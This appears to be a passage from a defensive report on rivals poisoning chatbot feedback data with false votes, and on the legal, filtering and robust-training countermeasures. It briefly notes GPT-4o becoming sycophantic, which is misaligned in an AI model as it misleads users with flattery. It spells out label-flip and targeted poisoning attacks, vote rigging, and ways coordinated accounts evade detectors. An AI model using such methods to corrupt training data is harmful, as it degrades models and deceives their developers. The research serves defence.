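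The target may be able to identify the attacker more easily than it seems. Anthropic said that it had linked the February campaigns to particular companies "with high confidence", using internet addresses, technical details of the requests and, in some cases, information from other companies. It traced some of DeepSeek's accounts to individual researchers, and matched the timing of MiniMax's campaign to MiniMax's own published plans. A false-feedback campaign run from thousands of accounts would leave some of the same traces. It might still be harder to detect, because the copying first stood out through a large number of similar requests aimed at the same few skills, while a malicious vote looks like any other vote.

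How much a company would fear exposure depends on where it is and what it has to lose. Public accusations don't seem to have stopped the copying. In February, Anthropic reported over 150,000 exchanges by DeepSeek, and in September it reported 12.1 million in two weeks of July. Moonshot's total rose from 3.4 million to 23 million. The periods differ, so these figures don't measure growth precisely. Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China, so the threat of losing a legitimate account means little there. An American or European developer with large corporate customers would have far more to lose from proof that it had sabotaged a competitor, and would be easier to take to court.

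### What the law says

Terms of service are the simplest legal obstacle. They bind whoever opens the account, and the platform can close the account or sue for breach of contract. Most leading developers explicitly forbid distillation, as Liu notes. OpenAI's terms also include a general ban on interfering with or disrupting its services. This could cover deliberately false feedback, but a user who just has odd tastes has broken no rule.

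In the United States, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act makes it a crime to knowingly send information to a computer and thereby intentionally damage it without authorization. The Act defines damage to include any impairment to the integrity of data, a program or a system, and a prosecutor could argue that this covers a poisoned model. The defence would answer that the platform had invited users to vote. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court read another part of the Act narrowly, holding that people who are allowed to use a computer system don't violate that part just by using it for an improper purpose. No court seems to have decided whether false votes on a chatbot count as damage.

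American competition law doesn't clearly cover this either. Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act bans unfair methods of competition and could apply to businesses that sabotage rivals, but only the Commission can enforce it, so the target couldn't sue under it. The Lanham Act lets companies sue over a competitor's false advertising, but a private thumbs-down isn't really an advertisement. The Commission also polices fake reviews, and its guides tell advertisers not to organise reviews in ways that distort what consumers think, according to Terms.Law's *Fake Reviews and AI-Generated Testimonials* (2025). But those rules protect shoppers who read reviews, and nobody outside the company reads the votes on a chatbot's answers.

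China's law comes closer to explicitly covering this conduct. The revised Anti-Unfair Competition Law, in force since October 2025, forbids businesses to use data, algorithms, technology or platform rules to disrupt a competitor's online service. It separately forbids them to abuse platform rules by giving other businesses fake reviews, directly or through someone else. It can also apply to conduct abroad that harms businesses or consumers in China. A court in Hangzhou has applied unfair-competition law to false content. OECD's *China's First AI-Generated Fake Review Case Ruled* (2026), a partly machine-written summary, reports that two companies ran AI tools that wrote fake recommendations for a social media platform. The court ordered them to stop and to pay 100,000 yuan (about $14,000) in damages, an amount that wouldn't deter a large AI developer.

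The European Union's AI Act mentions data poisoning, but it makes the potential victim responsible for guarding against it. Article 15 will require high-risk AI systems, such as those that help select job applicants, to have measures against attempts to manipulate their training data. Article 55 requires companies that offer the most powerful general-purpose models to protect them with adequate cybersecurity. Neither article punishes the person who casts the false votes, so a European developer seeking compensation from a competitor would have to rely on its contract with the account holders or on national law.

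## How can a platform keep malicious feedback out of its training data?

A company that suspects a rival of casting false votes can't rely on the courts, so it has to protect its own training data. It can restrict who votes, limit each account's influence, choose which votes to use, and search those votes for signs of an attack. Researchers have tested only some of these measures on preference data, mostly with disappointing results. The most dependable measure is the limit on each account, which works even if the company can't recognise a false vote.

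### Who may vote

The simplest rule is to ignore votes from new accounts. If only accounts older than three months count, a competitor that opens thousands of accounts today can't affect a model retrained next week, though it could open them early and wait. The rule also discards votes from honest newcomers, whose first-day heart reactions helped Meta predict who would stay.

Counting feedback only from paying customers is a stronger barrier. The comparison of hotel reviews on TripAdvisor and Expedia suggests that fake criticism is less common where reviewers have to buy something first. However, free users then have no say in how the model develops, and they may want different things from paying ones.

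A platform can also ask voters to pass a test like Chatbot Arena's reCAPTCHA. Services that solve these tests typically charge for each one, as *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* points out, so requiring a test for every vote makes the attacker's cost grow with the number of votes. But honest users get nothing for voting and might stop if they had to take a test each time.

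A stricter option is to verify users' identities. Requiring a code sent by text message adds only cents to the price of an account. Official identity documents are much harder to obtain in bulk, but requiring one lets the company link a person's name to conversations about their health or their employer, and it excludes people without one.

In *Personhood credentials*, Adler, Hitzig and colleagues (2024), a group that includes employees of OpenAI and Microsoft, propose a way for people to show a website that they are real without revealing who they are. A similarly titled design study, *Personhood Credentials* (2025), describes how this works. An issuer checks the person and grants a credential. One version uses the pattern of the iris to confirm that each person is unique. The person then shows the website that the credential is valid by using a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method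 of proving a statement without revealing anything else.

These credentials are meant to stop Sybil attacks, in which one party operates many identities. They could prevent one worker from running 40 accounts, but they couldn't stop a competitor from paying 4,000 real people to vote dishonestly. Anyone who can't reach or doesn't trust an iris scanner would lose their vote.

### How much each account counts

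Suppose 10,000 honest users give five ratings each, and a competitor's 100 accounts give 200 each. The malicious accounts are 1% of all accounts, but they supply 20,000 of the 70,000 ratings, or 28.6%. If the platform uses at most five ratings from each account, the malicious accounts supply 500 of 50,500, or 1.0%. The competitor would then need 4,000 accounts to supply 20,000 ratings and regain its old share.

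Users can still rate as many responses as they like under the cap, because the platform can pick five of each person's ratings at random for training. This loses some honest feedback from the most active users.

The attacker's 4,000 accounts cost $400 at 10 cents each. If only people with a $20 monthly subscription can vote, the same accounts cost $80,000 a month.

But a subscription rule also removes honest ratings. If only 500 of the 10,000 honest users subscribe, they supply 2,500 ratings. The attacker's original 100 accounts, still capped at five ratings each, then supply 17% of the total instead of 1.0%. The attacker could get back to 28.6% with 200 subscriptions, which would cost $4,000 a month. The rule therefore raises the price of the attack by a factor of 10 instead of 200.

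The cap is also less effective against a narrow attack. The 100 accounts can still cast 500 votes on a single subject, and Hillel and colleagues needed only 200 poisoned examples to make a small model write insecure code. The platform could wait until many different accounts have voted on a subject before it trains on those votes. That would protect obscure subjects from a few attackers, but it would also delay or discard honest feedback, because few people ask about those subjects.

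### Which votes to use

Malicious users can do more damage when they choose what to vote on. A platform can prevent this by using only votes it requests on randomly chosen responses. If it asks about one response in 100, an attacker who wants to vote on a particular falsehood must bring it up about 100 times for each vote that counts. If each attempt takes half a minute and labor costs $10 an hour, each vote costs the attacker $8.33 instead of about 8 cents. Honest users spend no extra time, because they are using the service anyway.

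Random requests for votes don't fully remove the advantage of people who vote a lot, because many honest users will ignore the requests while malicious users will answer every one. If honest users answer a tenth of the requests, an attacker who accounts for 1% of all conversations supplies about 9% of the votes.

To block Hillel and colleagues' method, the platform could ignore votes on any response whose content came from the user's prompt. It would have to compare the response with the prompt instead of looking for known phrases, since the attack worked with several wordings. A crude comparison would also discard honest votes on proofreading and translation, where the response is supposed to follow the user's text. Hillel and colleagues contacted major AI companies about the problem but didn't test this or any other defence. The rule wouldn't affect Wei and Zhang's malicious users, who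 choose among ordinary outputs.

### Asking other people

A false vote is one that most genuine users would disagree with, so a platform can check a vote by showing the same outputs to someone it trusts. One comparison proves little, because a trusted rater will often contradict an honest vote too. In the kettle example, 27% of honest people preferred the long answer.

Several comparisons reveal much more about an account. Suppose, as an illustration, that people split 73 to 27 on every question. An honest voter and a trusted rater then agree

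$$0.73^2+0.27^2\approx 61\%$$

of the time, while a malicious voter who always picks the less popular answer agrees with the rater only 27% of the time. If the platform has trusted raters repeat 20 votes from each account and flags accounts with eight or fewer agreements, it catches 94% of the malicious accounts and wrongly flags 5% of the honest ones. With only five votes per account, flagging those with at most one agreement catches 59% and wrongly flags 8%. An attacker who responds to a cap by spreading votes over thousands of accounts therefore also becomes harder to catch.

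When attackers are rare, a check that wrongly flags 5% of honest users can flag more honest users than attackers. With 100 malicious accounts among 10,000 honest ones, and enough votes from each, it would flag about 94 attackers and 500 honest users. The platform should therefore quietly leave flagged accounts' votes out of training instead of closing the accounts.

Re-rating also fails if the attacker can give people a real reason to agree with the poisoned label. *The Alignment Illusion* (Duan, Yao and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack on image generators in which the attacker submits pairs of pictures for other people to judge. One picture in each pair is altered very slightly, so that it looks normal to people but resembles something else to the software that scores it. For example, a prompt that mentions a CEO can come with a picture that the software associates with baldness. When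 three annotators who didn't know about the attack judged 120 of these pairs, the majority preferred the attacker's picture in 91.67% of them. An independent check would therefore approve most of the poisoned labels. Users who can only vote can't carry out this attack, because the platform's own model makes the pictures.

Platforms can also look for agreement among ordinary users, without trusted raters. Simple majorities are vulnerable to anyone with enough accounts, so Community Notes, the fact-checking system on the social network X, looks for agreement between people who usually disagree. Users propose notes on misleading posts, other users rate them, and the system predicts each rating as

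$$\mu+i_u+i_n+f_u f_n.$$

Here $\mu$ is an overall average, $i_u$ measures how generous the rater is, and $i_n$ measures how helpful the note is in general. $f_u$ and $f_n$ represent the viewpoints of the rater and the note. If only one side likes a note, the last term accounts for its support and $i_n$ stays low. X shows a note publicly only if $i_n$ passes a threshold, typically 0.40. About 8% of the notes in a January 2025 data release had "helpful" status.

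This is much harder to manipulate than a count of upvotes, but *Gaming Consensus* (Selvam, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) identifies a weakness. The system infers people's viewpoints from their past ratings, so a group of accounts can build histories that make them look politically diverse and then all support the same note. In a simulation with X's data, 100 such accounts each rated 100 existing notes and ended up spread across most of the range of viewpoints. Among notes that had at least ten ratings and scored below the median, fewer than ten coordinated ratings would have pushed up to 10.7% over the threshold.

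Four of the study's authors work on Community Notes. The study tested only the core formula, without X's other protections, and X has since deployed countermeasures. The attackers had an unusual advantage, because X publishes both its code and everyone's ratings, and a chatbot company would publish neither. However, the method needs many people to rate the same thing, while most chatbot responses go to one person. A chatbot company would have to show some responses to several users with different tastes, or treat similar responses as the same.

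### Searching for false votes

The simplest detectors flag unnatural behaviour by a single account. In *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging*, some attackers abstained whenever the model they wanted to promote wasn't in the comparison. The researchers discarded the next 200 votes from any account that had given the same verdict many times in a row. Even with a threshold of 100 identical verdicts, this removed 80% of the attackers' gain. But this defence works only against repeated verdicts, and attackers can spread their votes over several accounts.

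*Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* measured how many malicious votes an account could cast before a detector identified it. The detector caught attackers who voted at random on models they didn't care about, but attackers who followed the public ranking easily escaped it. Adding noise to the published ranking made them easier to catch but made the ranking less useful. A chatbot company can avoid this problem by keeping its users' preferences secret, though Wei and Zhang's attacker would still have a good idea of them from its own customers.

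Platforms can also look for groups of accounts that act alike. X searches for cliques of people who rate the same notes, and Anthropic traced the networks that copied Claude partly through shared technical details. Selvam and colleagues don't analyze clique detection, so their results don't show how many malicious groups it catches or how many honest ones it flags.

Other filters examine the data instead of the accounts. Paudice and colleagues proposed label sanitisation in 2018 to find examples with suspicious labels, and Meta-Sift followed in 2023. Researchers developed these methods for tasks such as classification, where the label "dog" on a picture of a cat is wrong, but a vote for a rambling answer might be sincere. Wu and colleagues argue that even people who screen preference labels by hand can't reliably identify false ones.

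A label flip also leaves both outputs unchanged, so a filter that uses only the outputs cannot detect it. Wu and colleagues therefore put the preferred output first in each pair before searching for outliers, so that a reversed label would change the order, but the filter still had little effect.

Duan and colleagues provide some of the clearest figures on false alarms. They tested six detectors on poisoned preference pairs and set each to wrongly flag either 1% or 5% of clean pairs. Some used Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far an example lies from the centre of the clean data, relative to the data's spread. Others used Isolation Forest, which looks for examples that a few random cuts can separate from the rest. The last two used the scores of a clean reward model.

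| What the detector examined | Poisoned pairs found at 1% false alarms | Poisoned pairs found at 5% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred image, Mahalanobis distance | 6.4% | 23.8% |
| Preferred image, Isolation Forest | 0.3% | 2.6% |
| Difference between the images, Mahalanobis distance | 1.1% | 5.3% |
| Difference between the images, Isolation Forest | 0.0% | 1.1% |
| Reward of the preferred image | 3.0% | 8.6% |
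| Gap between the two rewards | 1.1% | 4.5% |

A detector that flagged pairs at random would find 1% of the poisoned pairs at the lower setting and 5% at the higher one, so several of these detectors were no better than chance. In a dataset of 100,000 pairs with 2,000 poisoned ones, the best detector would remove 476 poisoned pairs and 4,900 clean ones at the higher setting, lowering the poisoned share only from 2.0% to 1.6%. Duan and colleagues warn that even this detector may have partly recognised which program made the pictures rather than the poisoning.

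These results don't transfer directly to malicious voters, because Duan and colleagues designed their pictures to look normal and win honest votes. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* reports a similar failure with written training examples, where most configurations of its three text anomaly detectors found no poisoned examples. Those attackers also supplied their own material. A malicious voter leaves even less for such a filter to find, since the target's model wrote the responses. However, votes that go against popular taste should be easier for other people to contradict.

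### Unusual users and careful attackers

Wei and Zhang themselves raise the main objection to this filtering, which is that it can also remove the genuine preferences of minority groups and bias the model against them.

The check with 20 re-rated votes could remove most honest users who hold a minority preference. Suppose the same 27% of users always prefer long answers. They would agree with trusted raters as often as the malicious voters did, so the check would flag 94% of them. About 98% of the remaining votes would then favour short answers, and the company would conclude that hardly anyone likes long ones. This would distort its picture of users more than many attackers could. A broader panel of trusted raters wouldn't solve the problem, because even a perfectly representative panel mostly disagrees with a minority.

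Research on real annotators confirms that removing some of them can change the results. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) filtered out annotators whose responses were highly inconsistent. This reversed the majority's judgement of what was harmful for 18.6% of prompts and moved average ratings by more than 13 points on a 100-point scale. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that inconsistent responses often don't express real preferences, so they would see part of this change as an improvement. Their result shows that a company can't assume filtering is neutral, though it doesn't show that the filter excluded a minority's views. Shi and colleagues worry that recent methods for cleaning preference data, which typically rely on aggregate statistics, could overlook subtle but valuable judgements.

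Wei and Zhang's attacker tries to escape such filters by staying close to genuine preferences, which limits the damage. In the re-rating example, a malicious account could hide by sometimes voting honestly, but those votes help the target, and the account still risks being flagged if it often votes falsely. Even with the best mix of honest and false votes, the attacker would do only about 27% of the harm that the same accounts could do without the check.

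The same limit follows from Wei and Zhang's theory. Let $W=e^{R}$ be the genuine weights of the outputs and $\tilde W=e^{\tilde R}$ the false ones. If $\sigma$ stands for the standard deviation, then

$$\mathrm{Cov}(W,\tilde W)\;\ge\;\sigma(W)\,\big[\sigma(W)-\sigma(\tilde W-W)\big].$$

The attack requires a negative covariance, which is possible only if $\sigma(\tilde W-W)$ is larger than $\sigma(W)$. Someone who clicks at random gives every output the same weight, which makes the two equal. So by this measure, an attacker who wants to make the model worse has to deviate more from genuine preferences than a random clicker does. A platform that can recognise random clicking across enough votes should therefore have some chance of recognising the attack too.

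This argument applies best to an attacker who wants to make the whole model worse. False votes on only one subject would make almost no difference in an overall comparison, as in Wu and colleagues' attacks on single answers.

Nobody seems to have measured this trade-off properly for malicious votes. Wei and Zhang don't compare penalty strengths or run any filter against their attack. Their search produces a range of compromises between damage and stealth, but they report the resulting reward for only one. Duan and colleagues measured false alarms, but for a different kind of attacker. A useful experiment would combine real users with varied tastes and malicious voters who know about the filter, then count how many votes the filter removes from each group.

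## Can training tolerate feedback that is partly false, and can damage be caught before release?

Some false votes will get past any filter, so it matters how the training method treats them. Several published methods tolerate wrong labels, but most assume the errors are accidental. If an attacker chooses which labels to falsify, such a method can be worse than using no protection.

### Accidental errors and chosen ones

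Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, assume that chance reverses every preference label with the same known probability $\varepsilon$, whatever the comparison is about. If $L$ is DPO's usual loss, they replace it with

$$\frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,L(\text{recorded label})-\varepsilon\,L(\text{opposite label})}{1-2\varepsilon}.$$

On average, the subtraction cancels the effect of the errors. In the kettle example, 73 of 100 people prefer the short answer. If chance reverses 30% of the labels, the short answer keeps about 59.2 votes, and the corrected loss recovers the true share:

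$$\frac{0.592-0.3}{1-0.6}=0.73.$$

If an attacker also reverses 30 labels, but takes all of them from people who preferred the short answer, the short answer has 43 votes left. The correction then lowers 43% to 32.5%, which is even further from the truth, because the method assumes that errors ran in both directions and discounts some votes for the short answer as accidental when none were.

Chowdhury and colleagues modified direct preference optimization (DPO) to correct for false labels. They point out that when a label is false, their method pushes the model harder in the wrong direction than ordinary DPO does. The method still works because most labels are true and accidental errors have no pattern. They reversed 40% of 10,000 comparisons at random and trained GPT-2 Large to write positive film reviews. Ordinary DPO reached an average reward of 0.88, while the corrected version reached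 0.99, the same as training on clean labels. In theory, if a fraction $\varepsilon$ of labels is wrong, the correction needs $1/(1-2\varepsilon)^2$ times as much data as clean training, or about six times as much when 30% are wrong.

Mandal, Kamalaruban and colleagues (2024), in *Corruption Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, allow for a far more hostile situation, in which an attacker inspects the whole dataset and then alters up to a share $\varepsilon$ of the comparisons in any way. The defender fits a reward model, drops the share $\varepsilon$ of comparisons that fit it worst, fits it again, and repeats until the fit stops improving. Because the fitted model may still be wrong, the method then looks for behaviour that does well under every reward model that remains plausible.

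Dropping the worst-fitting labels works if the answer that honest users prefer still has a majority. If the attacker reverses 10 of the 73 votes for the short kettle answer, that answer still leads 63 to 37. The worst-fitting votes are then those for the long answer, and dropping 10 of them leaves 63 to 27, or 70% for the short answer. If the attacker reverses 30, the short answer trails 43 to 57, and the honest votes for it now fit worst. Dropping 30 of those leaves 13 to 57.

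The guarantees also depend on how varied the data are. In the best case, the error bound is roughly proportional to $\varepsilon$, the share of false labels. Under one weaker assumption, it can grow with $\varepsilon^{1/4}$, so the platform would have to cut that share to a sixteenth to halve the bound. Mandal and colleagues report only preliminary simulations in a grid world and leave language models to future work. Wu and colleagues tried a simpler version of the method on a chatbot's reward model, and it failed.

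### Scoring comparisons by the damage they could do

In *Robust Direct Preference Optimization Under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*, Yang, Xu and Lai (2026) calculate how much harm each label could do if it were false and reduce the influence of the most dangerous ones, without trying to work out which labels are false.

Each comparison's score is the size of the fixed shift in slope that flipping its label causes in log-linear DPO,

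$$s_i=\beta\,\|\Delta\psi_i\|,$$

where $\Delta\psi_i$ is the difference in features between the two responses. Two nearly identical responses score close to zero, and two very different ones can score up to $2\beta$. The score is the same whether the label is true or false, so an attacker can't lower it by flipping the label.

The platform picks a number $K$ that it believes is at least the number of false labels. Trim-K removes the $K$ comparisons with the highest scores. Soft-Trim-K keeps them but gives the comparison ranked $r$ a weight of $e^{-(K+1-r)/\tau}$, where $\tau$ controls how gentle the reduction is. In the main experiment, the highest-scoring comparison kept about 9% of its weight, and the one ranked $K$ kept nearly all of its own.

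Yang and colleagues then bound the difference between the slope used in training and the slope that ordinary DPO would have had with only true labels. For Trim-K with $N$ comparisons, the difference is at most

$$\underbrace{\frac{K\delta+\sum_{j=1}^{K}s_{(j)}}{N}}_{\text{bias from discarding data}}+\underbrace{\frac{K\delta}{N-K}}_{\text{surviving flips}},$$

where $s_{(j)}$ is the $j$-th highest score and $\delta$ is the highest score left after trimming. The first part would exist even if nobody had attacked, because the discarded comparisons might have taught the model something that the rest don't. Since no score exceeds $2\beta$, this part is at most $4\beta K/N$. With 1,000 comparisons and $K=50$, that is $0.2\beta$. The part due to surviving flips is at most about $0.105\beta$, and if the highest remaining score is only $0.5\beta$, it falls to $0.026\beta$.

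These bounds don't show that trimming is better than doing nothing. Without any defence, 50 flips can shift the slope by at most the sum of the 50 highest scores divided by $N$, which is $0.1\beta$ or less here. The first part of the bound for Trim-K includes that quantity, so the guarantee with trimming is always weaker than the one without it. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their bounds don't rank the methods. The bias from discarding data may be much smaller than its upper bound, but only an experiment can show that.

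A given error in the slope also moves the model further when the loss is flat. Yang and colleagues therefore tested versions with a penalty that pulls the model towards a reference model from before DPO training. The penalty makes the loss less flat, but it also makes it harder for the model to learn what honest users want.

### When trimming helps

The main experiment used 160,000 comparisons from the Stanford Human Preferences dataset, and the attacks flipped 30% of the labels. Yang and colleagues call this a severe stress test rather than an estimate of real attacks. For each model, they measured the KL divergence between its probabilities for 100 candidate responses and those of a model trained with ordinary DPO on the true labels. The divergence is zero when the two sets of probabilities match.

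One attack flipped the labels with the highest scores. The other used Yang and colleagues' earlier greedy method to try to move the model as far in the wrong direction as honest training would move it in the right one.

| Training method | No attack | Random flips | Highest scores flipped | Targeted attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | 0 | 0.041 | 0.155 | 0.289 |
| Ordinary DPO with pull | 0.069 | 0.087 | 0.109 | 0.130 |
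| Trim-K | 0 | 0.039 | 0.018 | 0.335 |
| Trim-K with pull | 0.069 | 0.092 | 0.080 | 0.118 |
| Soft-Trim-K | 0 | 0.037 | 0.064 | 0.320 |
| Soft-Trim-K with pull | 0.069 | 0.089 | 0.093 | 0.123 |
| Chowdhury and colleagues' method | 0 | 0.010 | 0.304 | 1.079 |

The method in the last row corrects for accidental errors. It was easily the best against random flips, but under the targeted attack it ended up almost four times as far from the clean model as ordinary DPO did.

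Trim-K removed every false label when the attacker flipped the highest-scoring labels, because the attacker and the defender used the same scores. Against the targeted attack, it removed only 42% of the false labels, along with nearly 28,000 honest ones. About a quarter of the remaining labels were false, and the model did worse than with no defence.

Adding the pull made trimming useful against the targeted attack, but the pull alone provided about 93% of the improvement over ordinary DPO. WDPO, a method designed for cases where the training data differ from the data the model later receives, did better still, at 0.103. It also departed from the clean model by 0.096 when there was no attack, so it too gives up some learning from honest feedback for protection.

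Yang and colleagues repeated the targeted attack on smaller samples of 6,000 comparisons from three datasets. They used only two responses per prompt to calculate the divergence, so the figures aren't comparable with those above.

| Dataset | Labels flipped | Ordinary DPO | Ordinary DPO with pull | Trim-K | Trim-K with pull |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford Human Preferences | 5% | 0.015 | 0.030 | 0.018 | 0.030 |
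| Stanford Human Preferences | 30% | 0.110 | 0.043 | 0.126 | 0.039 |
| HH-RLHF | 5% | 0.015 | 0.039 | 0.015 | 0.039 |
| HH-RLHF | 30% | 0.120 | 0.072 | 0.150 | 0.071 |
| UltraFeedback | 5% | 0.010 | 0.023 | 0.013 | 0.024 |
| UltraFeedback | 30% | 0.071 | 0.032 | 0.077 | 0.030 |

When the attacker flipped 5% of the labels, the pull did more damage than the attack. The versions with a pull beat ordinary DPO on all three datasets only when the attacker flipped at least 20% of the labels. A platform that expects a competitor to control a few percent of its votes might therefore be better off with ordinary DPO.

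A real platform also has to guess $K$. Yang and colleagues flipped 20% of the labels and varied the defender's guess from 0% to 32%. Without the pull, higher guesses generally made trimming more harmful, and a validation test selected no trimming in 16 of 18 runs. With the pull, a wrong guess hardly mattered, mainly because trimming helped so little. Raising the guess from 0% to 32% reduced the divergence by only 1% to 8%. The validation test also required a model trained on true labels, and a platform that had such a model could release it instead.

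The comparisons that Trim-K removes are often the most informative, because a vote between two very different responses usually teaches a model more than a vote between two similar ones. The platform discards good data unnecessarily if $K$ is larger than the attack budget, and loses the guarantee if $K$ is smaller. In the main experiment, assuming a 30% attack when there was none worsened the result by 0.018 with Trim-K and 0.007 with Soft-Trim-K.

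The models were also very simple. The main experiment trained only 384 weights on top of fixed features from a small language model, and those features couldn't distinguish the two responses in 22% of the comparisons. In a further test with a tiny neural network, Trim-K with the pull achieved 0.115 under a 30% attack, compared with 0.141 for the pull alone. Recalculating the scores during training lowered the 0.115 to 0.106. But the guarantees don't extend to neural networks. None of these experiments trained a full language model or tested an attacker who adapted to the defence, for example by flipping only labels that score just below the cut-off.

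### Making it pointless to lie

Another approach is to design training so that nobody can gain by giving false feedback. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) considers people who may exaggerate their preferences to make the model suit their own tastes. A method is strategyproof if each person does at least as well by reporting their preferences honestly as by lying, whatever everyone else reports.

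Existing methods can reward a user for lying. Suppose a model can produce output A, worth 0.5 to each of two users, or output B, worth 0.75 to the first user and nothing to the second. A method that maximises total value picks A. But if the first user falsely claims to hate exactly what the second likes about A, A's apparent total falls from 1 to 0.5, below B's 0.75, and the method picks B. The liar gains 0.25 and the other user loses 0.5. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, a single liar can make one existing method's result almost arbitrarily bad.

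A training method is strategyproof if no one can gain by giving it false feedback, but this protection can make the model much less useful. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem about voting implies that a strategyproof method must either always follow one particular person or always choose between the same two options. Kleine Buening and colleagues use the theorem to prove that with $k$ people, such a method's worst-case benefit to users is at most $1/k$ of what the best model would provide, or 0.1% for 1,000 people.

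They therefore propose a method that is only approximately strategyproof. It estimates each person's reward weights separately, takes the median for each feature, and chooses the model that does best under a pessimistic reading of those medians. Exaggerating doesn't normally help, because a median depends on which side of it someone stands and not on how far away. The method requires that the model can vary each feature independently of the others. If $d$ is the number of features and $n$ the number of comparisons from each person, the possible gain from lying shrinks in proportion to $\sqrt{d/n}$. The shortfall from the best model is at most of the order of

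$$\sqrt{\frac{d}{k}}+k\sqrt{\frac{d}{n}}.$$

Ignoring constants, with 1,000 people and 10 features, each person must supply about 10 million comparisons before the second term falls to 1. The real requirement may be much lower, but the method suits a panel of dedicated annotators better than people who vote a few times a month. It also conflicts with a cap on ratings per account, because a cap leaves the platform with very little data about each person.

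Strategyproofness doesn't protect against a competitor who wants the model to be worse for everyone. It removes the reason to misreport one's own preferences, but a saboteur who votes for bad outputs is reporting a true preference. Kleine Buening and colleagues assume that the people giving feedback represent the population the model should serve, so their measure of success would include the saboteur's preferences too. They distinguish their problem from deliberate corruption of the data.

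The median could still help by accident. If seven people give brevity a weight of 1 and three saboteurs give it −5, the average is −0.8 but the median is still 1. The protection is weaker when honest people disagree. If honest weights are spread evenly from 0 to 1 and a fifth of all accounts report the lowest possible weight, the median falls from 0.5 to 0.375. Because each account counts as a person, a competitor with enough accounts can move the median as far as it wants.

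### Limiting what one signal can change

The pull in Yang and colleagues' experiments limits how far an update can move a model. RLHF normally includes a similar limit, the penalty with weight $\beta$. In the kettle example, false votes that reverse the reward gap cut the short answer's probability from 50% to 27% when $\beta$ is 1, but only to 38% when $\beta$ is 2. Honest feedback raises it to 73% when $\beta$ is 1, but only to 62% when $\beta$ is 2. Like mixing in real data, the limit reduces both the damage and the improvement.

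The limit also depends on which model is used as the reference. Suppose false votes give a bad answer an undeserved advantage of 0.1 in every round, with $\beta=1$. After one update, the model produces it 1.1 times as often as an equally good alternative. If each round uses the previous model as its reference, the ratio reaches 2.7 after ten updates, although no single update looked large. A service like Cursor that updates its model every few hours could complete ten rounds in days. Keeping an older model as the reference would prevent the steps from adding up, but it would also slow legitimate changes.

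Training on several reward signals can protect a model if an attacker can reach only one of them. With the weights in Meta's experiment, and if both rewards use the same scale, a less helpful response can outscore a more helpful one only if its lead in hearts is more than seven times its shortfall in helpfulness when hearts have the lower weight, or more than 2.3 times when they have the higher one. The weights matter, since GPT-4o became sycophantic despite having several signals.

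The signals also have to measure different things and come from different people. Two reward models trained on the same users' votes would learn from the same false labels. A helpfulness reward might miss that code skips a security check, but an automated test for that flaw would detect it however many people had upvoted the code.

### Comparing models before release

To check whether user feedback made a new model worse, a company can train a second model with the same settings and the same data except for the new user feedback. If people prefer the second model, the feedback has done harm. Comparing the new model with the one it will replace can't show whether feedback caused a decline. The test requires an extra training run, but a company could save money by running it on a smaller model or only on the reward model.

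A platform needs many human judgements to detect a small difference between two models. If people prefer the model trained without the new feedback by 52% to 48%, it takes about 4,900 side-by-side comparisons to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. At 55% to 45%, it takes about 800. A narrow attack is harder to catch this way. If one prompt in 10,000 concerns the attacked subject, a random sample of 4,900 prompts will probably contain none about it. The platform would do better to search a large set of prompts for those on which the two models' answers differ most, and ask people to judge those answers.

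A platform can also look for slow drift by comparing the new model with a much older one. If people prefer each release's predecessor by 51% to 49%, detecting the decline between two consecutive releases would take almost 20,000 comparisons. After ten such releases, people would prefer the original by about 60% to 40% under the Bradley-Terry model, and 200 comparisons would be enough to detect that. If other improvements hide the decline, the platform still needs to compare the new model with the version trained without new feedback.

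The people who judge these comparisons shouldn't come from the feedback channel that the attacker may have corrupted. Suppose that in an A/B test, honest users prefer the old model by 52% to 48%, but malicious accounts supply 9% of the votes and always choose the new one. The new model then appears to win, with

$$0.91\times48\%+9\%\approx52.7\%.$$

The attackers might not need to know which model is which, because they can keep voting for the kind of answer they have been promoting. Paid raters from outside the service avoid this problem.

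A staged release still limits how many people a bad model reaches, and gives genuine users a chance to complain before everyone has it. If the platform keeps the previous version ready, it can withdraw the new one quickly, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o. But the false votes stay in the training data. The platform also has to set aside the feedback it collected since the last good version, or the next model may learn the same thing.

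Cursor and OpenAI already use parts of this process. Cursor tests for serious regressions and OpenAI runs A/B tests, but these checks target general quality. None of the experiments by Wei and Zhang, Hillel and colleagues, or Yang and colleagues includes a company that tests a poisoned model before release and decides whether to withdraw it.
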